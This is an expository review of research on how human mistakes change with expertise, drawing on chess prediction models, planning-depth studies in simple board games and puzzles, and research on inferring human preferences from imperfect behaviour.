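*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training one network for all levels, with both players' ratings as inputs. Changing only the player's rating changed the predicted move at most 22% of the time, and changing only the opponent's rating changed it at most 6% of the time. By this measure, players at very different levels have the same most likely move in most positions, though the chances of the other moves may differ more.

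A much simpler method also suggests that play overlaps across levels. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) divided Lichess games into seven rating groups and tried to identify the group from the sequence of moves alone. Using the first eight moves by each side, they were right 31.7% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The accuracy may be low partly because the method predicted each move from only the last four, without using the positions of the pieces.

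Under the Boltzmann model, the predicted chance of the best move should rise with every step up in rating. Tang and colleagues found that it did so in about 27% of positions in Maia-2, and in only about 1% in the original Maia networks. The other 73% aren't necessarily skill-anomalous, because a tiny dip between two neighbouring rating bands is enough to break the pattern. The result for the original Maia suggests that such dips often come from the networks rather than the players. Tang and colleagues treat them mainly as a flaw in the models, since players usually improve steadily.

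Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the Boltzmann model. In about 22% of positions, Maia-2 predicted a worse move at every level up to some rating and the best move at every level above it. If the predictions are right, weaker players' most common choice in these positions is a mistake, which the Boltzmann model rules out. Some of these mistakes may be trivial, since a move can be slightly worse than the best and still be good. But they show how the kind of mistake can change with skill, since players below a certain level mostly make the same wrong choice and players above it mostly don't.

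### What the strongest players do differently

Networks like Maia choose a move without looking ahead, which works less well for predicting the moves of very strong players. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million fast games from Lichess. Allie predicts each move from the moves before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. It matched 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. Its predictions of how long a player will think had a correlation of 0.70 with real thinking times.

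Zhang and colleagues then had Allie play people on Lichess, adjusting its level to each opponent's rating. Against opponents rated around 2500, it performed like a player rated about 2140. They report that it lost pieces in ways that strong players don't. When they let it search ahead, searching longer where it predicted a human would think longer, its performance against such opponents rose to about 2530. Searching also improved its predictions of human moves for players rated about 2300 or higher, but made little difference for weaker players.

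One explanation is that strong players combine a feel for plausible moves with careful checking, and a network without search learns only the feel. Another is that Allie was trained on too few games by such players. Carlson's *Matilda* (2026) provides some evidence against the second. The Matilda model starts with the 16 moves to which the newest Maia gives the highest probabilities, and adjusts those probabilities using an engine's evaluations. To measure what the evaluations contribute, Carlson trained two versions on the same games, one with the evaluations and one without.

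Without the evaluations, the extra training on strong players' games reduced the prediction error (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the move played) by only about 0.5%. Adding the evaluations reduced it by a further 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. The evaluations helped most when Maia's most probable move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it.

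Carlson found a similar pattern in the board game Go. An engine's evaluations barely changed the predictions for strong amateurs but improved them by about 2% for professionals. This held for professional games from 2014 and 2015 as well as 2025, so the professionals weren't just repeating moves they had learned from modern engines.

The Boltzmann model can explain part of this, because a higher β ties a player's choices more closely to the values of the moves. But the model doesn't represent habit separately, and the chess and Go results suggest that players can be good at spotting natural moves without being equally good at checking them. It is also unclear at what skill level checking starts to matter. Carlson had no engine evaluations for most positions from chess players rated below 2800, so the small gains at those ratings don't show that calculation is unimportant to those players.

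The newest Maia model, Maia-3, predicts human moves better than its predecessors at every skill level. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that it matched 57.1% of human moves on Allie's test positions, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search and 52.0% for Maia-2. Its lead was larger at higher ratings, even though it doesn't search. Some of the apparent need for search may therefore have been due to limits of the earlier networks.

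### The clock and the moves that came before

A player's skill also depends on the time available. Anderson and colleagues found that blunder rates in the three-minute games hardly changed until players had about ten seconds left for the rest of the game. At that point, they ranged from about 5% to 7.5%, depending on rating. As the remaining time approached zero, they converged on about 11% for everyone. In the Boltzmann model, stronger players start with a higher β, but the difference disappears as time runs out.

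Maia, Maia-2 and Maia-3 mostly avoid the problem by leaving out moves made in time trouble. Two models from 2026 instead use the clock to help predict the move. For *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) trained a network on 117 million Lichess games in which players had roughly ten minutes each. A version given only the position and the players' ratings predicted 47.6% of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2%. Each addition helped by a similar amount in all 11 rating bands.

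Clock information helped less in a comparison that started from a stronger model. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two copies of a network like Maia-3, one with information about the clock and recent thinking times and one without. The information improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points overall and by 2.5 points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left. The benefit grew with rating, unlike in Otter. They suggest that strong players manage their time more deliberately, which would make their behaviour in time trouble easier to learn.

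Dziwniel and Lu also checked whether the networks blundered as often as people do. In positions where players were very short of time, the players blundered on 11.6% of moves. Moves drawn at random from the predicted probabilities were blunders 11.4% of the time for the network given the clock time and 9.5% for the network without it. When they gave the first network the same positions but changed the clock to show plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. A model that ignores the clock averages over hurried and unhurried play, so it overestimates how well people play in a hurry.

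Otter's larger gain came from including the earlier moves. These should be irrelevant if only the values of the current options matter, since the rules of chess give players almost no reason to care how a position arose. Tang and colleagues left the earlier moves out of Maia-2 partly because they thought the effect was small. But McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had gained about 3 percentage points by including them, and Monroe and colleagues also found a substantial benefit. Otter's gain of 5 points may overstate the effect, because its version without history was much less accurate than Maia-2.

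Anderson and colleagues found that how a position arose also affects how often players blunder in it. For each common endgame position, they compared the blunder rates after the two moves that opponents had most often played to reach it. The rates differed by at least 5 percentage points in more than 10% of positions, and by at least 20 points in more than 1%. The opponent's last move may draw a player's attention to one part of the board and away from another. Or the way the game reached the position may reflect how well the player understands it. Anderson and colleagues describe this understanding as a kind of skill specific to the situation, which a rating can't capture.

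Blunders remain hard to predict. Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts them and calls this a limitation of all earlier human chess models. The main reason is that big mistakes are rare. Even when a player has a 10% chance of making a particular blunder, some sensible move is usually more likely, so the model's first choice is that move. Matching the overall blunder rate, as the network with the clock does, is easier than predicting which player will make which blunder.

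Predicting whether a player will blunder is easier than predicting which blunder they will make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, a separate network classified 68% of moves correctly from the position alone, and 72% when it also had information such as ratings and time. The network could also predict systematic errors, which many people make in the same position. For positions that recurred in many games, it was right 77% of the time about whether more than a tenth of players would blunder.

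### Mistakes that belong to one player

Two players with the same rating can also have different weaknesses. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes versions of Maia adapted to individual players. These personal models gave higher probabilities to their players' moves than the general model for 1900-rated players did, and this held for moves of every quality, including very large mistakes. If a personal model predicts a blunder that the general model doesn't, the player probably tends to make a kind of mistake that others mostly avoid. The paper proposes using such blunders as training exercises, since other players' success in avoiding them suggests that the player could learn to do the same.

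Personal models need a lot of data. According to Carlson, adapting Maia in this way improves accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but needs at least 5,000 games per player and doesn't work with about 1,000. Matilda's lighter method describes each player with 32 numbers and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. For 3,922 club players, this improved the prediction score by 1.1% on average. The score improved most for the weakest players (1.4% for those rated 1000 to 1250) and by only 0.3% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Carlson attributes this to weaker players choosing from a wider range of moves.

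The 32 numbers contained little information about a player's rating, as expected, because the network receives the rating separately. They therefore describe differences between players of similar strength. Some are habits or tastes, such as a favourite opening, and others are recurring mistakes. The results for very large mistakes suggest that personal models learn both, but a model that only predicts moves doesn't have to distinguish between them.

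## What changes in people's planning as they gain expertise?

A player can lose a game because they didn't notice a threat, stopped calculating too early, or misjudged the position they were aiming for. The losing move may be the same in each case, but practice could correct one of these faults without correcting the others. To tell the faults apart, researchers need a model of how people plan as well as a record of their moves.

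It is hard to estimate how far ahead people look in a game as complicated as chess, so *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler one. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about 12 million billion possible positions, far too many to search completely, but only a few patterns of pieces matter.

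### How the planning model chooses a move

The model scores a position by counting patterns: two adjacent pieces with room to become four, two separated pieces with room to become four, three in a row with the fourth square empty, and a completed four. Each type of pattern has a weight, which is added to the score for the player's own patterns and subtracted for the opponent's. Pieces near the centre earn a bonus. Patterns count differently for the side about to move, because that side can use them at once. The model then adds random noise to the score.

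Before each move, the model also drops some patterns at random for the whole search to represent lapses of attention. The probability of dropping any one pattern is the feature drop rate.

The model looks ahead using best-first search. It scores every legal move and discards, or prunes, those that score too far below the best. It then goes to the end of the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, scores the possible next moves there, and updates the earlier scores. After each round, it has a fixed chance of stopping and playing the highest-scoring move.

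Suppose two moves score 2.3 and 1.8. The model examines the first more closely and finds a reply that lowers its score to 0.3, so the second move now scores higher. If the model had stopped one round earlier, it would have mistakenly played the first move because it had searched too little.

Oversights produce a different kind of mistake. If the model has deleted the pattern for a completed four, it can prune a move that wins immediately. The chance of overlooking a pattern is the same whether the pattern is a small advantage or a win, so serious oversights can be as common as trivial ones, which the Boltzmann model rules out. Eye tracking supports this part of the model. Van Opheusden and colleagues show positions where players made moves to which a version without oversights gave a low probability. In most of these positions, the player had never looked at the square that this version ranked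 highest.

The model has ten parameters: five weights, the adjustment for the side to move, the pruning threshold, the stopping probability, the feature drop rate and a small chance of moving at random. No simple formula gives the probability of a move, because many combinations of noise and oversights could produce it. The researchers therefore ran the model repeatedly in each position and estimated the probability from how many attempts it took to reproduce the player's move. They chose the parameters that made each player's moves most likely, and tested the fitted model on moves they had held back.

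In games among 40 people, the model predicted 41% of these moves. Its predictions also correlated with how long players thought (0.35) and, in a separate experiment, with where they looked (0.54).

### What improved with practice

Van Opheusden and colleagues reduced the ten parameters to three measures. The first, planning depth, is the length of the line of play the model rates highest when it stops searching. The second is the feature drop rate. The third, heuristic quality, is the correlation between the score a position gets from its patterns and its true value.

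Thirty people then played computer opponents over five sessions. Their ratings rose by 90 points, enough to score about 63% against their former selves.

| Measure | Average change per session | Estimated effect on rating over five sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | +0.26 moves | +36 points |
| Feature drop rate | −1.2 percentage points | +46 points |
| Heuristic quality | −0.007 | −7 points |

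By the fifth session, players were planning about one move deeper and overlooking fewer patterns. They were also playing slightly faster, so the extra depth didn't come from taking more time. They hadn't become better at judging which patterns were valuable. The three effects add up to about 75 points, which leaves some of the improvement unexplained.

Van Opheusden and colleagues found similar changes among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a mobile app. Planning depth rose by roughly 0.9 moves between their first 20 games and their last 20. These users also became better at judging patterns, but they had started worse than the laboratory players. The researchers expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess or Go, where many useful patterns are not obvious to a beginner.

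The Boltzmann model's single β can't represent these separate improvements. Two players with the same rating might make quite different mistakes if one plans deeply but overlooks things and the other is attentive but stops early. In the planning model, oversights are fairly independent from one move to the next, but a player who usually looks only four moves ahead will keep missing wins that take six.

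Deeper planning doesn't always mean better play. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned about half a move deeper with 20 seconds than with 5, but played no better. The model suggests that they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit.

The estimated planning depths, typically four to six moves, are less certain than the changes with expertise. They are higher than players report, partly because the model often keeps searching when further search won't change its choice. A more sensible stopping rule lowers the estimates but preserves the increase with expertise. People might also use patterns that the model lacks, which could make their planning seem deeper than it is. But stronger players planned deeper and overlooked less in all 22 versions of the model in which the researchers could check this.

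### How much the planning model leaves out

A model that predicts 41% of moves might be missing something important, or the other 59% might be unpredictable. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) estimated the highest accuracy a model could reach by training neural networks to predict people's moves, much as Maia does in chess (*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*). They trained on 10.9 million games from the mobile app and enlarged the network until its predictions stopped improving.

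The largest network predicted 41.7% of moves in this data, compared with 34.9% for the planning model. On average, it also gave the move played about 1.35 times the probability that the planning model did (a difference of 0.30 in log probability). Even the network got most moves wrong, so many of people's moves in this game may be impossible to predict from the position alone.

The researchers then looked for positions where the network's predictions differed most from the planning model's. People often opened in a corner, especially the top left, for no strategic reason. They also blocked immediate threats in positions where the model had pruned the blocking move in favour of an attack elsewhere. Adding a preference for corners and extra weight for such threats to the model closed only about a tenth of the gap. A third change, which gave value to patterns with no room to become four in a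 row, didn't help further.

The remaining gap may arise partly because Kuperwajs and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all 1.2 million users. Those parameters describe one typical player, while a network can learn the mixture of choices that different kinds of players make. Still, these systematic differences show that a detailed planning model can be wrong about human mistakes too.

### Playing a game for the first time

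Most of these players had time to get used to the game. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with games they have never played. They created 121 games similar to tic-tac-toe, with different boards and rules. In some, only diagonal lines counted, and in others, a player who completed a line lost. In the main playing experiment, 302 people played against one another. Each played five unfamiliar games and tic-tac-toe, once each, and earned 50 cents per win.

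Their model of a newcomer, the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one step ahead. It gives each move the value

2^n₁ + 2^n₂ + 2^(1 − ξ),

where n₁ is the length of the longest line the move would make, n₂ is the length of the line it would deny the opponent, and ξ is its distance from the centre on a scale from 0 to 1. Small adjustments make winning more valuable and blocking usually a little less so. In a four-in-a-row game, the first term is 8 for a move that makes three in a row and 32 for a move that wins.

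The Intuitive Gamer then applies the usual Boltzmann formula, with β = 1, to values that describe how promising a move looks instead of how good it is. Suppose one move makes a single line of three and another makes two such lines, more than the opponent can block in one turn. The second move wins, but n₁ counts only the longest line, so both moves get the same first term. If they are otherwise alike, the Intuitive Gamer chooses each equally often, at any β. A newcomer who played this way would wrongly value the two moves equally whenever such a position arose.

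Collins and colleagues compared the Intuitive Gamer with an Expert Gamer, which uses a more sophisticated evaluation and looks about five moves ahead, and a Random Gamer. Over 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer assigned the move played about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice the probability that the Random Gamer did. It explained people's moves best in 37 of the 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which the players already knew, and some games where completing a line loses. Late in the games, versions that searched deeper did about as well.

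Another 314 people watched recordings of these games and predicted the next move. The Expert Gamer sometimes favoured strong moves that the observers didn't expect. In positions it evaluated as lost, it sometimes spread its choices over many moves because none could save the game, but the observers still expected particular moves. A Boltzmann model over true values has the same weakness, because it treats all moves in a lost position as equally good.

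The two sets of results are compatible if newcomers rely mainly on simple signs of progress and practice lets them check further ahead. They don't show that people start by looking one move ahead and progress to five, because Collins and colleagues used the same model settings for every player, while van Opheusden and colleagues fitted theirs to each person. The Intuitive Gamer's values also contain some foresight, since a line of three is useful only because it threatens to win later.

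### Depth also depends on the problem

Estimates of how far top chess players look ahead vary widely. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites averages between 3.6 and 5.4 moves from older studies and 13.8 moves from another. People may look further ahead when a problem requires it, rather than always planning to a fixed depth.

To test this, Eluchans and colleagues analysed 65 people's attempts at 90 puzzles on their phones. Each puzzle was a grid containing several gems, and the player had 60 seconds to draw a path that collected them all without visiting any point twice. In some puzzles, the player could simply go to the nearest gem each time. In others, the player had to plan a route through as many as eight gems to avoid a dead end.

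The researchers compared people's paths with those of eight planning programs, each of which planned for a different number of gems at a time, from one to eight. They used only the part of each path before the player first turned back. However many gems a puzzle required planning for, the program that planned for that number was most often the best match. This suggests that the same people planned only a few gems ahead when that was enough and further ahead when they had to.

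The evidence is weaker once the programs can make mistakes. Eluchans and colleagues tested versions that sometimes took a random step, and these matched people's behaviour better. Of these, a program that always planned for eight gems matched people about as well as one that adapted to the puzzle.

A version that made errors with the Boltzmann formula matched people less well in all the problems than the version with occasional random steps. The amount of randomness needed also increased with the depth the puzzle required. People's mistakes in these puzzles therefore looked more like occasional lapses than like choices that became steadily rarer the worse they were.

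Chess provides stronger evidence that people adjust how much they think. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12.5 million games. For each position, it measured how much a player could gain by thinking as the difference in winning chances between the move an engine preferred after a very shallow search and the best move found by a deep search.

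In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when this gain was 40 percentage points than when it was zero. Stronger players matched their thinking time to the gain more closely, although the difference was modest. Part of expertise may therefore be knowing when to think longer. A model with a single planning depth or a single β for each person would not represent this.

### What a mistake reveals about how far a player looked

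Engines can also show how well hidden a move's strengths and flaws are. An engine searches one step deeper at a time and revises its evaluations as it goes. Some moves look poor at first but turn out to be best, while others look good until a deep search exposes a flaw. In *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, Biswas and Regan call this change a move's swing. They measure it by adding up how much worse the move looked at each depth than at the final depth of 19.

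Players were much less likely to find the best move when its strength was hidden. The table shows how often they found it in tournament games.

| Rating | Best move looked good early (swing below 1) | Best move looked poor until late (swing of 4 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2200 | 62% | 21% |
| 2700 | 72% | 29% |

When a chess engine rates two moves as equally good, players choose the one it lists first about 58% of the time, according to Biswas and Regan. The Boltzmann model predicts that they would choose each equally often. The players can't see the list, but the engine had usually rated the first move higher in its shallower searches, which probably explains why players choose it more often.

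*Depth of Satisficing* applies the same idea to mistakes. In the 2008 world championship, for example, Vladimir Kramnik made a capture that an engine rated as good at search depths 9 to 14. At depth 15, the engine found the reply that Viswanathan Anand used to win. *Depth of Satisficing* uses 14 as a measure of how far ahead Kramnik looked before he was satisfied.

The analysis covered over a million moves from games played between 2010 and 2014. The average depth at which mistakes became visible rose steadily with rating, from near zero for novices to just above ten for the best players. It was lower on moves 26 to 40, when players are often short of time. *Measuring level-K reasoning, satisficing, and human error in game-play data* (2016), the paper behind the post, stresses that this measure distinguishes players of different strengths using only their mistakes.

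This is good evidence that mistakes change in kind as players improve, but it comes from averages over large groups, so it doesn't show that anyone could judge a person's skill from a handful of errors. An engine's depth also differs from a human's planning depth, because an engine examines far more continuations. A Boltzmann model might explain part of the trend, because stronger players make smaller mistakes and small mistakes may take longer to detect. That explanation doesn't apply when two moves have equal value, because neither is a mistake.

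### When knowledge causes mistakes

Stronger players do worse than weaker ones in some of the endgames that Anderson and colleagues studied. Experts' knowledge of familiar positions might explain this. Searching deeper and overlooking less don't explain it, because both should help a player in almost any position.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master remembered far more than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that experts remember groups of pieces, called chunks. As Russek and colleagues describe the theory, experts store typical moves and evaluations along with each chunk, so in a familiar position they can think of a move before they begin any search.

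Such memory can also help people search. Van Opheusden and colleagues asked 19 people who had practised four-in-a-row and 19 who hadn't to reconstruct positions from memory. In one position, 84% of the practised players correctly reproduced a line of three, compared with 42% of the newcomers. The researchers suggest that players who recognise important patterns quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so plan further ahead.

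But a familiar move can also keep a player from finding a better one. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave expert players a position with a well-known way to force checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who saw the familiar solution said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in that solution. When the position was changed so that the familiar solution no longer worked, they found the shorter one. In the original position, they were trying to improve on a solution that was already good enough, so they weren't satisficing in the usual sense.

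A player who doesn't know the familiar pattern can't be misled by it, so this effect could make knowledge harmful in particular positions. However, the experiment doesn't show that experts did worse than beginners, and the familiar solution still won the game. The effect could plausibly explain why stronger players blunder more in some endgames, but the experiment isn't direct evidence that it does.

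### Beyond board games

Board games have fixed rules and let players see the whole board, unlike most situations where people make decisions. Wei Ji Ma, a researcher on the four-in-a-row study, told Medical Xpress (2023) that it was crucial to connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life.

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, can make it hard to plan a series of everyday errands. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) had ten patients with such damage play four-in-a-row. These patients planned less deeply and overlooked more patterns than healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. This is indirect evidence that the game draws on some of the abilities people use in daily life, although the groups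 were small.

Experience seems to change what drivers notice. Crundall and Underwood (1998), in *Effects of Experience and Processing Demands on Visual Information Acquisition in Drivers*, recorded where people looked on different kinds of road. Experienced drivers changed how widely they looked depending on the demands of the road, while new drivers did so much less. This resembles the improvement in attention in four-in-a-row, but eye movements alone don't show how far ahead a driver plans.

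In medicine, experience can cause errors. In *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy Among Internal Medicine Residents* (2010), Mamede and colleagues asked junior doctors to review several cases and then diagnose new ones. Some of the new cases resembled the earlier ones but had a different cause. Second-year doctors did worse on these than on the other new cases, while first-year doctors did not. Both groups were still in training, so the error may become rarer again as doctors specialise.

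## Can skill be told apart from preference by watching behaviour?

Researchers can count mistakes in chess because they know that players want to win, but when they infer preferences, they don't know the goal in advance. Suppose a father loses a bishop in a game against his young daughter. He may have missed the threat, or he may have seen it and wanted her to win. The move looks the same either way, but a chess assistant should warn him about such threats only if he missed this one.

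Watching more games seems the obvious remedy. But without further assumptions, even a complete record of his behaviour would leave the question open.

### Many explanations fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and must infer R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so the difficulty can't come from a shortage of data.

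Even then, any reward function could be the right one, because a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs the observed policy π can be paired with any of them. The table shows five pairs of planner and reward function that fit the father's games equally well, and what an assistant would do if it believed each pair.

| Planner | Reward function | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
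| Pursues what he values, but overlooks some threats | Winning is good | Warn him about threats |
| Ignores the reward function and plays these moves anyway | Nothing matters | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for each move he actually plays | Keep him playing exactly as he does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus one point for each move he actually plays | Stop him playing as he does |
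| Pursues the opposite of what he values, and overlooks some threats | Losing is good | Help him lose |

The last pair reverses both the planner and the reward function in the top pair. The planner −p treats every reward as a penalty, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same.

This ambiguity is much worse than the one between β and the scale of the rewards, which leaves a person's trade-offs intact. Here the observer can't tell which outcomes are good. Watching an optimal person in many environments can resolve some ambiguities about rewards, but not this one, because the planner may be wrong in every environment.

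Guessing a person's preferences wrongly can lead to large regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one under the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some possible reward function. If the assistant must help either the father or the daughter to win, and has no idea which the father wants, its safest choice is to toss a coin, which still helps the wrong player half the time.

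### Do simple explanations help?

Most of the pairs in the table look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to rule them out. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function reproduces it. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The contrived pairs come close to this limit, because a program that generates the father's moves needs only a few more lines to award him a point for each one. The reversed pair adds little more than two minus signs to the true pair, so it is about as simple. These claims assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single letter stands for the true pair.

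Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is considerably more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to separate bias from preference in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to state how much of the price they would pay for chocolate comes from this bias and how much comes from liking chocolate. People from different cultures make such judgments differently, and one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions.

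This part of the argument is only a conjecture, and one weakness is that human behaviour is complex too, so the true pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to describe it. If people act by pursuing what they want with flawed planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might work the same way. The contrived pairs would then have to include that program, making them slightly longer than the true pair.

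Preferring simple theories has served physicists well, even though a similar argument applies to physics, since someone could describe the universe with empty laws and put its whole history into the initial conditions. The comparison is limited because physicists can judge a theory by its predictions, while all the pairs in the table predict the same behaviour. Even if the true pair is the simplest, it is only a few symbols shorter than its exact opposite, which is a small margin for an assistant to rely on.

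The result shows that inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions that come from somewhere other than the behaviour. It doesn't show that the inference is impossible. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. One such assumption is that chess players want to win, and all the evidence about chess mistakes depends on it.

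### Why better prediction doesn't solve the problem

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar view in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

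Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would repeat the person's mistakes. An assistant meant to do better than the person has to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard, and only a model of the person's errors provides a way to do this. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Networks like Maia, for example, can predict a player's blunder without representing it as a blunder.

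Christiano expects the problem to be manageable in narrow tasks such as driving, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Designing a city or running a company is different, because the decisions have wide consequences and nobody has a good account of what a person without flaws would do. As cognitive science advances, we might even learn that this question has no well-defined answer.

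### Learning biases from behaviour

If nobody can list all of people's biases, an algorithm might learn them from data instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Because of the impossibility result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two ways of learning how the person plans. One used some tasks where the observer already knows the reward function. The other assumed that the person is close to optimal.

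They tested both methods on simulated people, whose true rewards they knew. Each task was a 14-by-14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some simulated people gave in to nearby temptations, some saw only a few steps ahead, some misjudged the risk of slipping onto a neighbouring square, and some planned optimally. Each type also had a version that chose with Boltzmann noise.

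When the rewards for 7,000 tasks were known, the algorithm trained a neural network to imitate the planner on those tasks, then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour on 1,000 others. When no rewards were known, it first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann behaviour and left it unchanged while inferring rewards. They scored each method by how much true reward an agent would collect by planning with the inferred rewards.

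| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assume Boltzmann choices | 79.7% |
| Assume optimal choices | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases helped, most of all with simulated people who were noisy and prone to temptation. For one such group, learning from known rewards scored 98.5%, while assuming Boltzmann choices scored 77.3%. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, which lowered scores by about as much as learning the biases raised them. When the simulated people planned optimally, an exact planner that assumed optimal choices scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. The same exact planner scored only 8.7% when those people's choices were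 noisy.

The bottom row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without a starting assumption, the method predicted behaviour best but inferred almost useless rewards, so choosing between these methods by predictive accuracy would have meant choosing the one that failed. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72% of an optimal person's actions, while the two successful learning methods predicted 62% and 64%.

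The experiments all used small simulated worlds, and most of the simulated people were close to optimal, as the method without known rewards assumed. Shah and colleagues concluded that practical systems need to have some known human biases built in and learn the rest.

### Temptation, false beliefs and preferences

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built particular biases into their model. It allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which leads people to overvalue whatever is available soon. The model multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a higher k means a more impatient person.

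Suppose k is 1 and a woman values a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut shop at 6. When the café is nine steps away and the shop is six, she sets out for the café because it seems better, at 10/10 = 1 against 6/7 = 0.86. When she reaches the shop, the café is still three steps away and worth 10/4 = 2.5, while the doughnuts are worth the full 6, so she eats doughnuts instead. Someone who foresees the temptation might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

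The Boltzmann model would attribute the first woman's path to noise or a taste for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise are, given the path. In one test, a simulated walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking a detour to the café that avoided the doughnut shop. The model still gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three paths, 54% agreed.

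These figures are close to an even split, and the comparison was with other people's guesses because a simulated walker has no real preferences to check. The same path often had several good explanations. When a noodle shop on the way was closed, for example, the walker might have taken the detour to avoid temptation, or might have headed for noodles without knowing the shop was closed. Without information about the walker's knowledge or past choices, both the model and the participants favoured false beliefs or plain preferences over temptation as explanations.

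The model can separate these explanations only because Evans and colleagues chose in advance which biases to consider and how likely each was. Even an observer who knows the exact bias may not be able to work out the person's preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, analyse which reward functions remain indistinguishable when the observer knows how the person discounts the future.

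### What could break the tie

*Tasks with a known goal* are the most direct way to measure a person's errors. Suppose the father loses an attacked piece 5% of the time in league games, where he surely wants to win, and 30% of the time against his daughter. If he overlooks attacks equally often in both, he must be giving pieces away deliberately about 26% of the time (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.05 ≈ 0.30). But if he pays less attention when playing his daughter, oversights could account for every lost piece.

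An error pattern learned from tasks where a person's goal is known can help infer their goal in other tasks only if the pattern carries over. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. Evidence from games supports their caution, as both blunder rates and planning depth vary with the problem. Calibration is therefore safest when the two tasks are alike in difficulty, time pressure and stakes, but a change of goal often changes the stakes too.

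Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) separated skill from preference among radiologists in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Pneumonia diagnosis rates varied from 8.9% of patients for a radiologist near the bottom of the range to 12.3% for one near the top. The departments assigned patients more or less at random, so this gap could come from the radiologists' caution or skill, but not from differences between patients.

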